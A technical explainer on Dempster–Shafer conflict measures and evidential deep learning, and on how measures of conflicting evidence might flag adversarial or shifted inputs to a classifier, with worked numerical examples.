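# Conflicting evidence in evidential classifiers and the detection of adversarial inputs

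## Evidence, belief and conflict in a classifier

An evidential classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns inputs to classes and outputs both a probability and an amount of evidence for each class. The idea comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of belief that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in the 1970s. Evidential classifiers are used to help decide when to trust a prediction. A classifier that reads medical scans or road signs will sooner or later receive an input that somebody has tampered with, or one unlike anything in its training data. An ordinary classifier may well assign a high probability to the wrong class for such an input.

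Evidential classifiers keep evidence separate from probability because different amounts of evidence can produce the same probabilities. Suppose a classifier with three classes finds no evidence for any class in one image, giving (0, 0, 0), and substantial evidence for every class in another, giving (20, 20, 20). Both outputs convert to probabilities of one third each, so the probabilities alone cannot distinguish the images. Vacuity, the part of the uncertainty that comes from lack of evidence, does distinguish them. It is 1, the highest possible value, for the first image and 3/63, or about 0.05, for the second. The second image has plenty of evidence, but that evidence supports incompatible classes, a condition called conflict.

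### Mass functions

Dempster–Shafer theory distributes one unit of belief over sets of classes, whereas probability theory distributes it over single classes. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A mass function m assigns each set A of classes a number m(A) between 0 and 1. These numbers sum to 1, and the empty set is assigned 0. The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the true class is somewhere in A, where the evidence can't narrow it to a smaller set.

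Suppose the classes are car, van and bicycle, and a radar echo is too strong for a bicycle but fits a car and a van equally well. A reasonable mass function might put 0.6 on the set {car, van} and the remaining 0.4 on the full set of three. The 0.4 represents ignorance, because the echo might be a fluke that is not evidence for any class. A probability distribution would have to divide the 0.6 between car and van, although the echo gives no reason to choose any particular division.

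The belief in a set A, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A, and the plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A. For "car" the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1, since no evidence supports a car specifically or counts against one. For "bicycle" the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.4. Plausibility equals 1 minus the belief that the answer lies outside A, so the gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the evidence leaves open.

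### Dempster's rule and the conflict mass

Conflict, in the strict sense, needs at least two sources. A source is whatever supplies one piece of evidence: a feature, a sensor, a network, or an altered copy of the input. Dempster's rule is the standard way to combine two mass functions from independent sources. Multiply every mass in the first by every mass in the second, and give each product to the classes that the two sets have in common. Discard the products whose sets have nothing in common and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1 again. In symbols, with X for a set from the first source, Y for a set from the second and m₁₂ for the result,

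$$\kappa = \sum_{X \cap Y = \emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad m_{12}(A) = \sum_{X \cap Y = A} \frac{m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)}{1-\kappa} \quad \text{for every non-empty } A.$$

The discarded share, κ, is the conflict mass. Here is the calculation for classes a, b and c, with one source that puts 0.8 on a, another that puts 0.8 on b, and 0.2 on the full set from each:

| | m₂(b) = 0.8 | m₂(all) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
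| m₁(a) = 0.8 | 0.64, nothing in common | 0.16, goes to a |
| m₁(all) = 0.2 | 0.16, goes to b | 0.04, goes to all |

So κ is 0.64. The remaining products sum to 0.36, and dividing each by 0.36 gives masses of 0.444 on a, 0.444 on b and 0.111 on the full set. Class a has a belief of 0.444 and a plausibility of 0.556. Class c, which neither source supports, has a plausibility of 0.111.

κ is large only when both sources are committed and their commitments clash. Cut the support in the example from 0.8 to 0.3 on each side and κ drops to 0.09. Replace the second source with a wholly ignorant one, all of its mass on the full set, and κ is 0 while the first mass function passes through unchanged. At the other extreme, two sources that put all their mass on different classes give κ = 1, and the rule then has no answer, because nothing remains to rescale.

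Anyone building a detector has to save κ before the rescaling, because a single source could also supply the masses 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111 with no conflict. Only someone who already knows that the masses came from one source for a and one for b can calculate κ = 0.64 from them.

The independence requirement is also easy to violate. Two sources that each give the same class a support of 0.8 combine to 0.96, which is reasonable if the sources are independent. But the rule still gives 0.96 if someone mistakenly enters the same source twice, even though the second entry adds no evidence. κ is one of several measures of conflict, and not always the best.

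### Evidential deep learning

Neural networks don't output mass functions by default. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed a way to train them to do so, called evidential deep learning (EDL). An ordinary network ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. EDL replaces that layer with one that sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It treats the resulting number for each class, e, as the evidence for that class. These numbers don't have to sum to a fixed value.

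The evidence then sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors. When all its parameters equal 1, every way of dividing probability among the classes is equally likely. As the parameters grow, the distribution tightens around its mean. For K classes the definitions are

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k,\qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u = \frac{K}{S},\qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S},$$

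where S is the Dirichlet strength, b the belief in each class, u the vacuity and p̂ the predicted probability. Beliefs and vacuity together sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues work through a case with ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in the first class and a vacuity of 0.2. The strength must then be 10/0.2 = 50, the evidence for the first class 50 × 0.8 = 40, and the Dirichlet parameters (41, 1, …, 1).

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the K in the vacuity K/S as a prior weight, which EDL sets equal to the number of classes. Forty units of evidence give a vacuity of 10/50, or 0.2, with ten classes, but 1000/1040, or about 0.96, with a thousand. A vacuity threshold that works on one dataset therefore may not work on another with a different number of classes.

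The added 1 in α = e + 1 keeps K/S from exceeding 1. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) show that an ordinary softmax classifier fits the same scheme if one takes the exponentials of its raw outputs as Dirichlet parameters and leaves out the 1. K/S can then exceed 1, and they decline to call it vacuity. Adding the same constant to every raw output also changes S but not the probabilities, so a loss that depends only on the probabilities doesn't determine S.

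### What the training rewards

Nobody labels images with amounts of evidence. The network has to learn them from class labels alone, through its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and kept the one based on squared error, because the other two produced excessive belief and were less stable. With y equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the loss for one image is

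$$\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1} \;+\; \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first sum penalises wrong probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The third term penalises misleading evidence, meaning evidence for classes other than the true one. It removes the evidence for the true class (marked by the tilde on α) and measures how far the resulting distribution is from the Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all one. It does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

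Sensoy and colleagues explain the need for the penalty with handwritten digits. A network may learn that a large circle is evidence for a zero. Some sixes contain the same circle, but if there are few of them, reducing the evidence raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps producing evidence for a zero on those sixes. The penalty pushes evidence for the wrong class towards nothing. Its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't settle on producing no evidence for any class before it has learned anything.

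The two images from the beginning show the effect of that weight. Without the penalty, the conflicting output (20, 20, 20) has a loss of 0.68, lower than the 0.83 for the ignorant output (0, 0, 0). The probabilities are equally wrong in both, but the conflicting output has the smaller variance. At full weight, the penalty adds about 3.25 to the conflicting output's loss and nothing to the ignorant one's, which makes the conflicting output's loss much the larger of the two.

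Implementations differ in the penalty's final weight. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 1.0 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.01 for the much larger ImageNet. At 0.01, the conflicting output in the three-class example again has the lower loss, 0.71 against 0.83. ImageNet has far more classes, so the exact figures won't carry over. Hayta and colleagues also mention two papers that recommend dropping the penalty to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Anyone using conflicting evidence as an alarm should check this weight first, because it affects how often ordinary images set off the alarm.

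### From the Dirichlet output to a mass function

The beliefs and the vacuity of an EDL output form a mass function. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that the uncertainty mass is belief in the entire set of classes. The correspondence comes from subjective logic, a calculus of opinions that pairs every such set of beliefs with exactly one Dirichlet distribution, given a base rate a for each class, usually 1/K. The base rate also determines how much of the vacuity u is added to a class's belief b to give its probability p. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) writes the rule as p = b + u·a. With three classes and a base rate of 1/3, the evidence (20, 20, 20) gives each class a probability of 0.317 + 0.048/3, and (0, 0, 0) gives 0 + 1/3, so both give 1/3.

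The usual EDL output is a restricted kind of mass function. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) describes subjective opinions as a subset of the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory. The usual EDL output assigns mass only to single classes and to the full set of classes, so it cannot assign mass to "car or van" when a radar echo fits both.

The two traditions also combine sources differently. Subjective logic offers several operators for this. Cumulative fusion has the most direct interpretation in terms of Dirichlet distributions, and *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes it as adding the evidence from all sources. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* derives it from two observers who watch the same process at different times, where adding their counts is clearly correct.

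For a conflict detector the choice has consequences. With three classes, a mass of 0.8 on one class and 0.2 on the full set corresponds to 12 units of evidence. Combining two such sources gives:

| | Dempster's rule | Adding the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One source for a, one for b | a 0.444, b 0.444, all 0.111 | a 0.444, b 0.444, all 0.111 |
| Both sources for a | a 0.960, all 0.040 | a 0.889, all 0.111 |

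The top row is identical under both rules. In the bottom row, Dempster's rule leaves less ignorance after agreement than after disagreement, while addition leaves 0.111 either way, because vacuity after addition depends only on the total evidence. A system that sums the evidence from its sources and sets a threshold on vacuity therefore cannot detect disagreement between them, however strong. It has to compute conflict separately, from the individual sources, before adding their evidence.

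A single EDL network has no κ because it produces one mass function per input, and κ is defined between two. The closest measure within one output is dissonance, the uncertainty that arises when evidence of similar strength supports different classes. Most of the work in designing a conflict detector is finding a second source worth comparing with the first.

### How literally to take the evidence

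In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that 40 units of evidence should not be read as something like 40 observations. They show that a wide family of EDL losses makes the network fit a fixed target. When this target has a simple formula, the best possible output is α = 1 + ν·η(x), where η(x) holds the true class probabilities for the input x and ν is the reciprocal of the penalty weight. This formula does not depend on the amount of training data. Sensoy's squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but its formula is less simple. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger samples, accuracy improved, but the average uncertainty from lack of knowledge stayed nearly flat when it should have shrunk towards zero.

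The penalty weight affects conflict as well as vacuity. Suppose two ten-class networks fit their targets perfectly, but each puts all its evidence on a different class. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the target evidence is 10, the belief is 0.5 and κ is 0.25. With a weight of 0.0001, the belief is 0.999 and κ is 0.998. The disagreement is the same in both cases, and only the penalty weight has changed. Shen and colleagues tested a range that includes both weights and found that smaller weights made the networks better at detecting unfamiliar images.

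In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude that EDL doesn't represent lack of knowledge faithfully in absolute terms. They also note that detection needs only a relative measure, on which bad inputs tend to score higher than ordinary ones. But a builder can't reuse a cut-off for vacuity or κ from another network.

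### Bad inputs and how to score a detector

The bad inputs are either adversarial or shifted. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier err or misstate its confidence. The classic way to make one is the fast gradient sign method, which computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. A shifted, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a different distribution than the training data, not necessarily through malice. An example is a letter given to a digit classifier.

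According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), users expect a trained evidential network to output high evidence for the right class, low evidence for the others, and high vacuity for inputs unlike its training data. Sensoy's loss trains the network directly for the first two. It involves no shifted inputs, so users can only hope that the network generalises in a way that produces the third.

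The first experiments were still encouraging. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1 and found that a softmax network classified it as a 2 with high probability between about 60 and 100 degrees, while the uncertainty of their evidential deep learning (EDL) network rose sharply from about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, and trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the other five. In both tests, the EDL network was more uncertain than the alternatives. On digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, dropout, a rival method, kept the highest accuracy but was overconfident when it erred, while the EDL network gave its wrong answers high uncertainty.

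For these comparisons, however, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, because the competing methods output only probabilities. Entropy depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread, so evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 20) both give the maximum. The experiments are good evidence that EDL gives less overconfident probabilities on bad inputs, but they can't show whether the network found little evidence in those inputs or conflicting evidence.

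A system can act on an uncertainty score by abstaining, or refusing to answer, when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Hayta and colleagues plot the usual trade-off for a speech-command classifier, in which a stricter threshold raises accuracy on the accepted inputs but lowers coverage. A system that abstains to catch adversarial inputs should have high coverage on ordinary inputs and low coverage on adversarial ones. If it answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary inputs and 200 of 1,000 adversarial ones, its coverage is 95% and 20%. Both figures are needed, because a system that never answers has an ideal adversarial coverage of 0%, but its ordinary coverage is also 0%.

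The other common measure, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random bad input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Since only the ranking counts, AUROC suits a score whose absolute size means little. But it also averages over thresholds that no one would use, including those that reject most ordinary inputs, which is a reason to ask for coverage figures as well.

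Disagreement among sources could reveal a bad input that a confidence score misses. Denœux showed that even plain logistic regression, which separates two classes by a weighted sum of features, is equivalent to combining one small mass function per feature with Dempster's rule. Each feature adds a weight of evidence to one class or the other. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, whereas the conflict κ grows with both. Totals of 2 for one class and 0 for the other give a probability of 0.88 and no conflict, while totals of 5 and 3 give the same probability with a κ of 0.94.

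A threshold on κ easily separates those two inputs, but no threshold on the probability can. The arithmetic doesn't show whether adversarial and shifted inputs fall in the second group more often than ordinary inputs do. If ordinary inputs fall there just as often, κ only adds false alarms. A fair test therefore sets the thresholds on both scores to accept the same fraction of ordinary inputs, then compares how many adversarial and shifted inputs each accepts.

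## Choosing a measure of conflict between two belief functions

A threshold on κ detects disagreement only if κ is high when sources disagree and low when they don't. κ fails this requirement in a common case, and most proposed replacements fail it in other cases. Papers on these measures often refer to belief functions rather than mass functions, but the two contain the same information, so a program can compute every measure below from the masses.

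### κ and the weight of conflict

κ is still the usual starting point. *FNBT* (2025), a paper on combining evidence from several sources, calls it the classical conflict coefficient. Shafer also used a logarithmic version, the weight of conflict, which *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory* defines as

$$\mathrm{Con}(m_1,m_2) = -\ln(1-\kappa).$$

For the earlier pair of sources, one with 0.8 on a and one with 0.8 on b, κ is 0.64 and the weight is 1.02. Because of the logarithm, weights add when more sources are combined. If a third source also puts 0.8 on a, its κ with the combined result of the first two is 0.356, which gives a weight of 0.44. The two weights sum to 1.46, which is the weight for κ = 0.768, the conflict mass that all three sources produce together.

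For a single pair of sources, the weight ranks inputs in the same order as κ, so both give the same AUROC. The choice matters when a detector averages over several pairs. Three pairs with a κ of 0.9 each have an average κ of 0.9 and an average weight of 2.30. Pairs with κ values of 0.9999, 0.6 and 0.6 have a lower average κ, 0.73, but a higher average weight, 3.68. One pair with extreme conflict can therefore dominate the average weight, and a pair with κ = 1 makes it infinite.

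Papers also differ in what they mean by "weight of conflict". Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (first presented in 1992), and Daniel, in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount*, both use the term for κ itself. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

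### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

| | concussion 0.99 | tumour 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| meningitis 0.99 | 0.9801, nothing in common | 0.0099, nothing in common |
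| tumour 0.01 | 0.0099, nothing in common | 0.0001, goes to tumour |

κ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the surviving 0.0001 by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001, so the tumour gets a belief of 1. Both doctors thought a tumour nearly impossible, yet the rule makes it certain. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, works the case with 0.9 and 0.1 instead. κ falls to 0.99, but the shared diagnosis still gets a belief of 1.

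Zadeh blamed the rescaling in Dempster's rule, and Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, questioned its validity, particularly for probability distributions. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* goes further and argues that the rule cannot manage conflict between sources at all.

The simplest defence is that the doctors' statements allow no other conclusion. Each doctor assigns a mass of exactly 0 to the diagnosis the other favours. If both are fully reliable, concussion and meningitis are impossible, and only the tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer given the same zeros.

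Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, answers a more technical version of the objection. Zadeh had recast the theory in terms of relational databases and conjectured from that model that some bodies of evidence can't be combined. Yen builds a different database model, in which the masses are conditional, and argues that the conjecture doesn't restrict Dempster's rule there. (Both this reply and Zadeh and Ralescu's paper date from the 1980s, although the online copies carry the year 2013.)

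A more useful reply drops the assumption that both doctors are right. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the case following a 2005 paper by R. Haenni and gets a plausibility of 0.99 for meningitis, 0.99 for concussion and about 0.02 for the tumour. The odds are roughly 50 to 1 that the patient has meningitis or concussion. Assigning each product in the table to the union of the two diagnoses, instead of their intersection, gives the same figures. This method assumes only that at least one doctor is right.

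Even a little doubt about the doctors removes the absurd result. The standard way to express doubt is discounting, which multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to the full set. With a reliability of 0.99 for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.490 each and the tumour 0.015. The absurd result therefore depends on the doctors' zero masses, and the rule's defenders are right that it only follows its inputs. But removing the 1% doubt raises the tumour's mass from 0.015 to 1. A rule this sensitive is a poor choice for sources that overstate their certainty, as neural networks often do.

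EDL gives some protection here, because the vacuity K/S is never 0, so every class keeps some plausibility. This protection weakens as evidence grows. For example, if the doctors' reliability is 0.99999, leaving 0.00001 for ignorance, the tumour still gets a belief of 0.835.

Zadeh's objection concerns the belief that remains after rescaling. In the example, κ is correctly high both without the doubt (0.9999) and with it (0.980), so a detector that recorded κ would flag the conflict in both cases.

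### A source can conflict with itself

κ runs into trouble when the sources agree. Take a source that splits its mass 0.5/0.5 between two classes and compare it with an identical one. Half of the product falls on incompatible classes, so κ is 0.5. For two identical sources that spread their mass evenly over ten classes, it is 0.9. In general, if a source puts a mass of p on each single class and none on larger sets, its κ with an identical source is

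$$\kappa(p,p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2 .$$

κ can be high between two identical belief functions even when they leave some mass on the full set. In the three-class example, two outputs with the evidence (20, 20, 20) have a κ of 0.605, almost as high as the 0.64 between the source for a and the source for b. According to Daniel, Almond discussed such cases in 1995.

Martin describes the auto-conflict of a source, which is the mass assigned to the empty set after combining the source with itself several times, and notes that it never decreases as copies are added. For the 0.5/0.5 source, it is 0.5 with two copies, 0.75 with three and 0.998 with ten. An ensemble of ten networks that agree perfectly about an ambiguous digit would therefore show almost total conflict, so a cut-off for κ chosen with two sources is useless with ten.

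κ can be positive even when two mass functions are identical. This is arguably correct, because κ is the probability that two independent draws, one from each mass function, pick incompatible sets. Two fair coins, for example, land on different sides half the time even though their distributions are the same. But a detector needs to measure how much the mass functions themselves disagree, and κ doesn't measure that.

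The quantity 1 − Σp² in the self-conflict formula is the Gini impurity, an ordinary uncertainty score that depends only on the predicted probabilities. If two networks give nearly the same probabilities, with little or no mass on the full set, κ between them is close to that score. A high AUROC for κ is then no evidence that disagreement between the networks improved detection beyond what confidence alone provides. A fair experiment would report each network's κ with itself as a baseline.

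### Distance is not conflict

An obvious repair is to measure how far apart the two mass functions are, since a distance from a source to itself is always 0. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) calls Jousselme's distance the most popular and most cited measure of dissimilarity. *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* (2025) gives the formula:

$$d_J(m_1,m_2)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(\mathbf m_1-\mathbf m_2)^{T} D\,(\mathbf m_1-\mathbf m_2)},\qquad D(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

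Here each mass function becomes a vector with one entry for every set of classes, and the matrix D counts two sets as similar if they share most of their members. With ten classes D has 1,024 rows and as many columns. EDL outputs have mass only on single classes and the full set, so for them the formula shrinks to

$$d_J^2=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k (b_{1k}-b_{2k})^2+\big(1-\tfrac2K\big)(u_1-u_2)^2\Big].$$

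The distance between the source for a and the source for b is 0.8, and the distance between a 0.5/0.5 source and its copy is 0. Both results are sensible. But with three classes, the distance between a source that is certain of a and one that is wholly ignorant is √(2/3), or 0.816, slightly more than the distance between the two sources that contradict each other. κ is 0 in this case, because the ignorant source does not contradict the certain one.

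The error grows with the number of classes, K. Certainty and ignorance are √(1 − 1/K) apart, which is 0.949 for ten classes, while two sources certain of different classes are 1 apart. If a car's camera goes dark while its radar is certain of a class, a detector that used this distance would report nearly maximal conflict, even though the camera has only stopped providing evidence.

Other geometric measures share the problem. Martin discusses one that is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two plausibility functions. It gives 0.244 for certainty against ignorance over three classes, which is smaller than 0.816 but still not 0.

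### Liu's two numbers

In 2006 Weiru Liu proposed using κ and a distance together, because each misleads in a different case. The distance compares betting probabilities, which divide the mass on each set evenly among its classes:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(x)=\sum_{A\ni x}\frac{m(A)}{|A|},\qquad \mathrm{difBetP}=\max_{A}\big|\mathrm{BetP}_1(A)-\mathrm{BetP}_2(A)\big|.$$

Under the proposal described in *Generalized Evidence Theory* (2014), two sources conflict if both κ and difBetP exceed a threshold ε. The source for a and the source for b have (κ, difBetP) = (0.64, 0.8), so they conflict at any threshold below 0.64. A 0.5/0.5 source and its copy give (0.5, 0), and a source certain of one class and a wholly ignorant source give (0, 0.667) over three classes. Neither of these two pairs of sources counts as conflicting, because one of the values is 0.

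Liu's measure is misleading when two sources prefer the same class with very different strength. Suppose one source is certain of a, and the other puts 0.3 on a and divides the remaining 0.7 equally among nine other classes. Both favour a, and the second source gives each other class less than 0.08. Yet κ and difBetP are both 0.7, so the sources count as conflicting at a threshold of 0.5. Daniel makes the general criticism that the measure can misclassify sources that support and oppose the same classes to different degrees.

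The threshold is also a weak point. *Generalized Evidence Theory* says that no threshold is absolutely meaningful for all pairs of mass functions, so the choice is subjective and varies between applications. Someone building a detector can choose more easily than most users, because they can count the false alarms a given ε causes on ordinary validation inputs. The two numbers also don't give a single ranking, which AUROC requires. Ranking inputs by the smaller number is a simple solution that matches Liu's rule exactly.

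### What should a measure of conflict satisfy?

Destercke and Burger (2013), in *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions*, started from the properties that conflict has for plain sets and carried them over to belief functions. For independent sources, Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, list five requirements:

- Conflict is 0 exactly when the sources are compatible, and 1 exactly when no set that one source supports overlaps any set that the other supports.
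- Swapping the sources changes nothing.
- Making a source less precise never increases the conflict.
- Against a wholly ignorant source, the only conflict is whatever inconsistency the other source already contains.
- Splitting a class into subclasses, in both sources alike, changes nothing.

Jousselme's distance violates the third and fifth properties. The distance between two sources that are both certain of class a is 0, but replacing one of them with total ignorance raises it to 0.816. Splitting class b into two subclasses then raises it to 0.866, although the evidence has not changed.

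κ satisfies all five. The list does not require a source to have zero conflict with itself, and this omission is the main dispute in the field. Martin includes that requirement in his own axioms, along with another under which conflict is 0 exactly when one mass function is included in the other. His measure multiplies Jousselme's distance by 1 minus a degree of inclusion, which is the share of one source's sets that lie inside the other's.

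Martin's measure handles the textbook cases but suits EDL badly. It has a strict and a light version, which count inclusion differently. In the light version, a set counts as included if it lies inside at least one set of the other source. Every set lies inside the full set, and every EDL output has some mass there, so the conflict between any two EDL outputs is 0. The strict version gives 0.4 between the source for a and the source for b, but it counts sets regardless of their mass, so a small amount of evidence for another class can change the score. The inclusion axiom is also doubtful. If one source puts all its mass on "car or van" and the other puts all its mass on "van or bicycle", both may be right and κ is 0, but Martin's measure gives 0.816.

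Destercke and Burger's alternative is to measure the inconsistency of the combined result before any rescaling. The combined mass on the empty set is one such measure, and it is κ. The other asks whether any single class remains fully plausible:

$$\kappa_\pi = 1-\max_x \mathrm{Pl}_{12}(x) = 1-\max_k\,(b_{1k}+u_1)(b_{2k}+u_2).$$

The second form applies to EDL outputs. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) calls this the degree of strong conflict. It is 0.8 between the source supporting a and the source supporting b, and 0 between certainty and ignorance.

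Pichon and colleagues treat κ as the weakest of a family of conflict measures. The measure κ_N is the mass on the empty set after combining the two sources without rescaling and then combining N copies of the result. In their example, a ship could be heading for Savona, Genoa, La Spezia or Livorno. An algorithm that compares the ship with known routes assigns mass 0.6 to the first three ports, 0.3 to Savona, Genoa and Livorno, and 0.1 to La Spezia and Livorno. A human operator excludes Genoa, assigning 0.7 to the other three ports and 0.3 to Savona and Livorno. Every set from the algorithm overlaps every set from the operator, so κ is 0, and Savona is the sensible guess. But no single port fits all the evidence, so κ₂ is 0.061 and κ₅, the strongest measure in this case, is 0.387. Someone who relied on κ₅ might refuse to combine the sources.

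For EDL, the stronger measures differ most visibly from κ when one output contains no evidence. Comparing evidence of (20, 20, 20) with (0, 0, 0) gives κ = 0 but κ_π = 0.635, and all of that conflict was already present in the first output. Conflict within a source also raises κ_π when the two sources are identical. For a 0.5/0.5 source and its copy, κ_π is 0.75, which is higher than κ. These measures are good for checking whether any answer fits all the evidence, but they don't isolate disagreement between sources.

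### Internal and external conflict

Daniel (2011) separates the conflict inside one belief function from the conflict between two, and both from mere difference. His measure of internal conflict is the gap between 1 and the highest plausibility of any single class:

$$\mathrm{IntC}(m)=1-\max_x \mathrm{Pl}(x).$$

This measure needs only one source. For an EDL output, it equals 1 minus the largest belief minus the vacuity. It is 0.635 for evidence (20, 20, 20) and 0 for (0, 0, 0), so it distinguishes the two images even though their probabilities are identical.

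For the external part, Daniel rescales each source's single-class plausibilities to sum to 1 and calls the result p. He then looks only at classes where one source's p is above 1/K, the uniform level, and the other's is below it. With D for the set of those classes,

$$C(m_1,m_2)=\min\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{k\in D}|p_{1k}-p_{2k}|,\;\kappa\Big).$$

The source for a and the source for b have an external conflict of 0.571 and no internal conflict. A 0.5/0.5 source and its copy have an internal conflict of 0.5 and an external conflict of 0. Taking the minimum with κ matters when sources are imprecise. In Daniel's example with six classes, one source is certain of the first class and the other is certain only that the answer is among the first four. The sum is 0.375, but κ is 0, so the measure correctly gives 0.

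The sharp boundary at 1/K causes a different problem. With ten classes, if one source is certain of a and the other puts 0.11 on a and 0.89 on b, the external conflict is 0.445. Moving 0.02 from a to b drops the second source's support for a below 0.1, and the conflict jumps to 0.91. Small fluctuations in a network's output could therefore switch an alarm on and off. Daniel mentions an improved way of choosing the classes for more complicated situations.

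Daniel also revives an older proposal by Harmanec, who measured conflict as the uncertainty gained by combining two sources with Dempster's rule. The measure assigns each belief function the highest entropy of any probability distribution compatible with it. Conflict is the combined function's value minus the smaller of the two sources' values, or 0 if that difference is negative. The source for a and the source for b each have a value of 0.92 bits, and their combination has 1.39, so their conflict is 0.47 bits. But the measure misses weak disagreement. If two sources each put 0.5 on a different one of two classes and the rest on the full set, both already have the maximum value of 1 bit. Combining them can't increase it, so their conflict is 0, although κ is 0.25.

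Pichon and colleagues leave it as future work to split their own measures into internal and external parts. A rough split of κ needs only arithmetic: subtract the average of the two sources' self-conflicts. For EDL outputs the remainder is

$$\kappa_{12}-\tfrac12(\kappa_{11}+\kappa_{22})=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k(b_{1k}-b_{2k})^2-(u_1-u_2)^2\Big].$$

The corrected κ and the short formula for the squared Jousselme distance both start from the squared differences in belief. The distance adds a term for unequal ignorance when there are more than two classes, while the corrected κ subtracts a term for it. If both sources have the same vacuity, the two formulas give the same value, so a distance is safe to use as a measure of conflict when the sources have about the same amount of evidence. The corrected κ isn't a finished measure, because it can be negative. For example, it is −0.302 for (20, 20, 20)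 against (0, 0, 0).

Here are the main measures on four pairs of sources. The first three pairs have three classes and the last has ten.

| Measure | 0.8 on a against 0.8 on b | 0.5/0.5 against its copy | Certain against ignorant | Certain of a against 0.3 on a, rest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Strong conflict κ_π | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0.80 | 0 | 0.816 | 0.52 |
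| Liu's second number | 0.80 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Martin's measure, strict | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Daniel's external conflict | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| κ minus average self-conflict | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Only the first pair is a clear disagreement between committed sources. Daniel's measure is the only one that is 0 for the other three pairs, though whether it should be 0 for the last is debatable. If the second source is normally as certain as the first, a sudden drop in its certainty may justify an alarm even though its top class hasn't changed.

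### What the combination rules do with the conflict

A system usually has to give an answer as well as an alarm, so it needs a rule for combining the sources. The rules mostly agree on the products that don't conflict. They differ in where they send the rest. For the source for a and the source for b, with κ = 0.64, the results are:

| Rule | a | b | Full set | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0 |
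| Smets | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Yager | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |

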